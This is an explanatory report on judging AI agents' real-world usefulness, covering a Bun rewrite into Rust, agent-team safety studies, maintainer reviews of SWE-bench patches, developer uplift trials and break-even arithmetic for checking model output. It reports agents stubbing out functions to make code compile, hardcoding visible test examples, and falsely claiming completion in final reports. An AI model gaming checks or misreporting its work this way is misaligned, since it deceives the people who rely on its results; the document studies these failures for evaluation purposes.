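The effort setting can matter even more. GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose from 50.5% at its lowest setting to 66.4% at its highest, the best result of any model at that setting. But Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell from 60.4% to 56.3% with more effort.

### Rewriting a program that already has tests

Rewriting a program in another language suits repeated attempts, because the old program already shows what the new one should do. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig. Its tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on the new version too. On one operating system, the test suite had 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million individual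 checks.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. When one copy wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning. Once the files existed, the copies worked through the compiler's 16,000 error messages and then the failing tests. In the first two days of full test runs, failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, the owner of Bun, thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year by hand.

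The weaker intermediate checks were easy to pass without doing the work. When Sumner asked Claude to make all the parts compile, it replaced some functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing useful. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The agents still had a good deal of human supervision. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before applying them to all 1,448. For most of the 11 days he watched the output and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong. Before merging the new version, he made sure that the tests were running and that the agents hadn't skipped any. He also read much of the code.

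The new version passed every test but still had 19 known regressions, which the team later fixed. One came from an assertion that looked the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, but Rust leaves debug assertions, and any code inside them, out of the release build. The code inside this one added a file to a list that the development server needed, so the release build failed while the debug build worked.

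After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of security review with Anthropic's Claude Code Security and dealt with the findings. It also began round-the-clock fuzzing of every part of Bun that reads code or data files, feeding each part huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. When the fuzzer finds a bug, Claude proposes a fix and a person reviews it. This had led to around 15 proposed fixes by July 2026. About 4% of the new code was still in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler relaxes some of its memory checks.

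### Teams of agents that check less

Sumner's reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, but teams of agents don't always improve their work by reviewing it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that such review often fails. The researchers gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of one manager and eight programmers. In one experiment, the job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

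The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. With 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients, a program that caught 27 and treated nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them.

The teams' programs missed more sick patients. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. Missing cases also saved money, so these gaps reflect a different balance between catching cases and saving money, not simply worse programming.

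The researchers used another Claude model to review the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams tended to finish their own part and stop. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was on average 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. After the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

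Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, raising the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. When the manager also wrote a safety document before dividing up the work, the gain was 32 points.

The size of the problem is hard to predict. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview but 12 to 17 for the other models. Failing to check also explained less of the difference on that task. All of the models were versions of Claude, and both programming tasks required a choice between safety and a business goal.

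Two advantages may explain why review worked better for Bun's agents. Their tests ran the whole program, and Sumner took responsibility for the result. In the ordinary sepsis teams, no agent had the job of checking the whole program, even when reviewers were added to each part.

### Who checks the rest?

Tools come closest to making models reliable when a check is easy to run, hard to pass with faulty work, and covers the whole job. Lean provides such a check for a proof, and Bun's tests mostly did for a rewrite. For other work, tools may only reduce how much a person has to check.

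Voting can help decide what a person should check. Suppose a harness reads each of 100 receipts three times and sends a person every receipt on which the readings differ. If the model is right 90% of the time and its errors are random and rarely match, the person will see about 27 receipts and catch nearly all the mistakes. But if half of those errors come from five receipts that the model always misreads in the same way, the readings of those five will agree, and their wrong amounts will go into the spreadsheet unchecked. The job will seem to be going better, because the person will have only about 14 receipts to check.

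Even in programming, where tests are common, people often make the final decision on whether to accept a model's work. Over ten months, GitHub's Copilot coding agent proposed 878 changes to one of the main codebases of Microsoft's .NET team, which makes widely used tools for running software. The team accepted 535, or 61%. It remained responsible for everything it released and did not lower its standards for code from an agent.

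When a task requires judgement, checking the work can take as much skill as doing it. An agent reviewing expense claims can add up the dinners, find duplicates and list doubtful claims within minutes. But if the company's rules depend on who attended each dinner and why, someone who knows this still has to go through the list, and their time is part of the cost of using the agent.

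## How should progress be judged against success in practice?

A company choosing an agent to process its expense claims can look up benchmark scores. Those scores leave out the time its staff will spend writing requests, checking results and fixing mistakes, so a model's score can rise a good deal while the people using it see little change.

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of differences between its time-horizon tasks and ordinary jobs. For example, few of the tasks punish a single mistake, and the environment hardly changes unless the agent changes it. No model in METR's original study passed more than 30% of the half of the tasks that METR rated messiest. On jobs from METR's own codebase, its engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors. A model that can keep up with a newcomer may therefore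 be little help to someone who knows the work well. A time horizon is a poor guide to what will happen in a particular workplace, but Witkin goes too far in concluding that the METR graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers, since agents have also improved on OpenAI's real research tasks.

Automatic grading covers only what a program can check. A test can show that code returns the right number, but not that a colleague will understand it next year. If an agent can see the tests, it may write code that passes them and does little else.

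Even a real improvement may not change what the user has to do. Suppose a model's success rate on expense claims rises from 80% to 90%. It now makes half as many mistakes, but the user doesn't know which tenth of the claims are wrong and still has to check them all.

### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of attempts. Researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and found that none was ready to add to the project. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests for the new code, and three had poor or missing documentation.

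The researchers estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes, on average, to finish each of the four. The average for all 15 was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that had failed. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours per job. If these rough estimates are right, even failed attempts could save some time that a pass rate doesn't measure, although reading them would reduce the saving.

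METR later put the question to maintainers, the people who decide what goes into open-source projects. SWE-bench Verified is a popular benchmark of 500 real software problems from such projects, graded by automatic tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

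The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below their automatic scores. Some of the rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem.

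Claude Opus 4 passed clearly more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers approved hardly any more of its work because much of the newly passing code was poor. Code quality then improved with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Someone following the benchmark would have seen the progress one model earlier than someone waiting for usable code.

METR doesn't take the result as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a change after review. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems. The researchers found weak evidence that approval rates were rising more slowly than test scores. The difference between the two rates of improvement was smaller and no longer statistically significant when they included only models that had been the best of their time.

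Tests can also be too harsh. OpenAI warns that open-source developers often write tests with one particular solution in mind, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one of them. Baker (2026) notes in *Passing tests are not enough* that in February 2026 OpenAI also gave contamination, where benchmark answers end up in a model's training data, as a reason to stop relying on SWE-bench Verified to measure frontier progress.

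### High scores on visible examples

A coding agent that can practise on a few examples may learn to handle those examples and little else. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on building other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers, from written descriptions. The coding agent could test its work repeatedly on two example cases. The researchers then ran the finished agent on six cases that the coding agent had never seen.

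In 11 of 50 runs, the product scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples at the end of development. Those 11 products averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. In one of them, the coding agent had written the two examples directly into the code.

The unseen cases deliberately covered requirements that were in the description but not in the examples, so part of the drop came from unfinished work. Five other tasks, in which the coding agents had to improve an existing agent, allow a fairer comparison because the visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. The agents' chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the unseen ones. Picking the version with the highest visible score also favours versions that scored well by chance, which would explain some of the difference.

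In a smaller experiment on the translation task, the average score on unseen cases rose from zero with no examples to 34.3 with two, but was no higher with four (33.2).

The coding agents' reports were more reliable when the agents admitted problems. In six of the 42 final reports on newly built agents, the coding agents claimed a completion that the records contradicted, but the records never contradicted a report in which they admitted partial failure. The study's models included GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, so newer models may do better.

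### Do the tools save developers time?

Time saved on real jobs is a more direct measure of success in practice. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at METR with 16 developers and 246 jobs. The jobs took two hours on average and came from large projects the developers had worked on for about five years. AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each job. When it was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

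The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed that it had cut their time by 20%.

Unreliable output was probably one reason the developers in the METR study took longer with AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. They also knew their projects so well that AI could help them less, and the researchers warned against applying the result to unfamiliar code or small new projects. The estimated slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% more time. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, puts the chance of a slowdown at only 66% to 79%, after allowing for the differences usually seen between repeated medical and economic trials.

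The models in that trial are now old. In February, METR (2026) reported a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 jobs. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals included zero. METR writes these results as −18% and −4%, which is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding (2026)*, a review of research on AI programming, describes the original group's result as essentially unchanged, although it had moved from 19% more time to 18% less.

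The follow-up probably understates the benefit, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20, the kind where AI saves the most time. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't easily say how long each task had taken.

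METR called the data "very weak evidence" for the size of any speed-up, although its *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest that newer models speed developers up materially. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* adjusts for the missing developers and jobs, using deliberately generous assumptions, and gets a 20% speed-up, compared with METR's overall figure of 6%.

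METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the problem of chosen jobs by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that gives a model extra training, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot did not compare either model with working by hand, and it used only one task, whose result was easy to measure.

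A better model doesn't always lead to more finished work. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and developers using it in Claude Code had to go back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) reports on a study of this period by Yining Hua of Harvard, which found that the rate at which the developers got work merged barely changed. The study also found that adopting a coding agent had made a much larger difference than moving to a better model.

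Hua's study was observational, so something else may have changed in those weeks. It and METR's pilot can also both be right. If a project can merge changes only as fast as its maintainers can review them, writing code faster won't add much. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers whose individual gains persisted while review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster than the gains. *The Customer Is the Builder (2026)* cites research by Demirer and colleagues, who found smaller gains in projects and releases than in commits, the individual changes that developers save as they work. Developers also published more new applications, but total use didn't rise to match.

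People report much larger gains when asked how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The difference may arise because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an attractive dashboard that a research project doesn't need. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew how far the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own gains.

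### No scale with equal units

These results can't be combined into one figure for how much AI has improved. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but a benchmark point doesn't represent a fixed increase in ability. Going from 50% to 51% removes one failure in 50, while going from 98% to 99% removes half the failures. Either step could represent a large or a small gain in ability.

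More elaborate measures have the same problem. Epoch AI calculates its capabilities index by assuming that benchmark scores rise with ability along a particular S-shaped curve. On that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves can fit the scores about as well but would give different units.

Even when progress is measured by time horizons, which are in hours, whether it looks steady or explosive depends partly on the choice of scale. The time horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6. That gain in hours was larger than all earlier progress combined, but it amounted to only about one and a quarter doublings.

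Lewis accepts that a model with a higher score is probably better, though the score can't show by how much. A top rank also doesn't mean that a model is good enough for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two leaders on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

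Someone deciding whether to use a model for a particular job can avoid the problem of unequal units by counting minutes or money. The result applies only to that job, but that is enough for the decision.

### When does a model save time?

Suppose an expense report takes 60 minutes by hand. Asking a model to do it takes 5 minutes and checking the result takes 15. If the check catches every failure and the user then does the report by hand, the average time at a success rate of $p$ is

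$$T = 5 + 15 + 60(1-p).$$

This is less than 60 minutes when $p$ is above one in three. So a model that fails most of the time can still be worth using, as long as the user gives up on a bad result immediately.

If the user argues with the model for 30 minutes before giving up, each failure costs 90 minutes on top of the request and the check:

$$T = 20 + 90(1-p).$$

The model now has to succeed more than 56% of the time. Limiting the argument to 10 minutes would lower the threshold to 43%.

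No check catches everything. Suppose one failure in ten gets past the user, and each of these costs ten hours later, perhaps because someone has to recover a wrong payment. The average failure then costs

$$0.9 \times 90 + 0.1 \times 600 = 141$$

minutes, and the threshold rises to about 72%. If a missed error cost 50 hours, the threshold would be about 90%.

| Success rate | Immediate redo by hand | With 30 minutes of arguing | With arguing and missed errors |
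|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62 min | 83 min | 119 min |
| 50% | 50 min | 65 min | 91 min |
| 70% | 38 min | 47 min | 62 min |
| 90% | 26 min | 29 min | 34 min |
| 99% | 21 min | 21 min | 21 min |
| Break-even success rate | 33% | 56% | 72% |

For a user who argues with the model but misses no errors, raising the success rate from 50% to 70% turns a loss of 5 minutes into a saving of 13. Raising it from 90% to 99% saves only another 8 minutes, because making the request and checking the result still take 20.

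Dropping the check would save 15 minutes, but every failure would then add ten hours. The average time would be $5 + 600(1-p)$, which is shorter than with checking only if the model succeeds more than about 96.7% of the time. At 95%, a user who stopped checking would spend 35 minutes per report instead of 27. At 99%, the time would fall from 21 minutes to 11. The last few points of reliability can therefore save a lot of time, but only for someone who has good evidence that the model has reached them.

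### Testing a model on one's own work

A user can get much of this evidence from old jobs.

1. Collect 20 or 30 recent jobs with their original files and requests. Take them in the order they arrived, because people who choose may leave out the messy ones or the ones where AI would help most. Set some aside and don't look at the model's results on them while improving the instructions.
2. Decide in advance what counts as a usable result, and have the person who would use it do the grading. That person shouldn't know which model produced it. Adding some human work shows how strict the grader is, as it did with METR's maintainers.
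3. Run each job several times, starting afresh each time. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol extend the same program three times under the same conditions, it scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.
4. Reword some of the requests, for example by making them shorter or changing the order of the details. A model that works only with one carefully tuned request may fail when a colleague writes it.
5. Record the minutes people spend on requests, checks and repairs, along with the waiting time and the price. In *SWEeper-Bench (2026)*, a test of finding and fixing bugs, Grok 4.6 passed 59.0% of tasks and Qwen 3.8 Flash 57.5%. Grok took 12 minutes per task and cost $6.41, while Qwen took 102 minutes and cost $0.76.
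6. Repeat the test with each new model, changing nothing else at first.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes something similar on a larger scale, in which people use the latest AI on a fixed set of tasks whenever a new model comes out. With 50 tasks of about an hour each, this would cost around $10,000 per model. A test on one's own work needs less paid time if the jobs are short, but grading several runs of each job can still take days.

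### How many runs are enough?

A small test can often show whether a model saves time. If 18 of 20 different jobs succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 70% to 97%, all of it above the 56% that a user who argues with the model for half an hour needs in order to save time. If only 14 succeed, the interval runs from 48% to 85%, which includes 56%, so the user needs to test more jobs to decide.

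Showing that a model is reliable enough to leave unchecked takes far more. If its true success rate were 99%, the chance of $n$ successes in a row would be $0.99^n$. To support the statement "at least 99% reliable" with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

The tester therefore needs 299 independent runs without a failure. A single failure raises the number to 473.

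| Statement to support | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% reliable | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% reliable | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% reliable | 299 | 473 |

The tester has to fix the number of runs and allowed failures before starting, because someone who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will accept unreliable models too often. The test is also hard to pass. Even a model that succeeds 99.9% of the time has only about a 74% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure.

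Ten runs of each of 30 jobs provide weaker evidence than 300 independent runs. Suppose a model always fails on reports with duplicated receipts, and these make up 5% of a company's reports. A random set of 30 reports has a 21% chance of containing none of them, and the model could then pass all 300 runs. To generalize to all the company's reports, the tester needs 299 different reports, chosen at random. Repeated runs are still useful for telling random failures from consistent ones.

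Someone who files one expense report a month would need almost 25 years to collect 299 of them, and would have to start again with each new model, so they have little choice but to keep checking. A company that handles thousands of reports could collect enough in a day, although someone would still have to work out the correct answer for each one.
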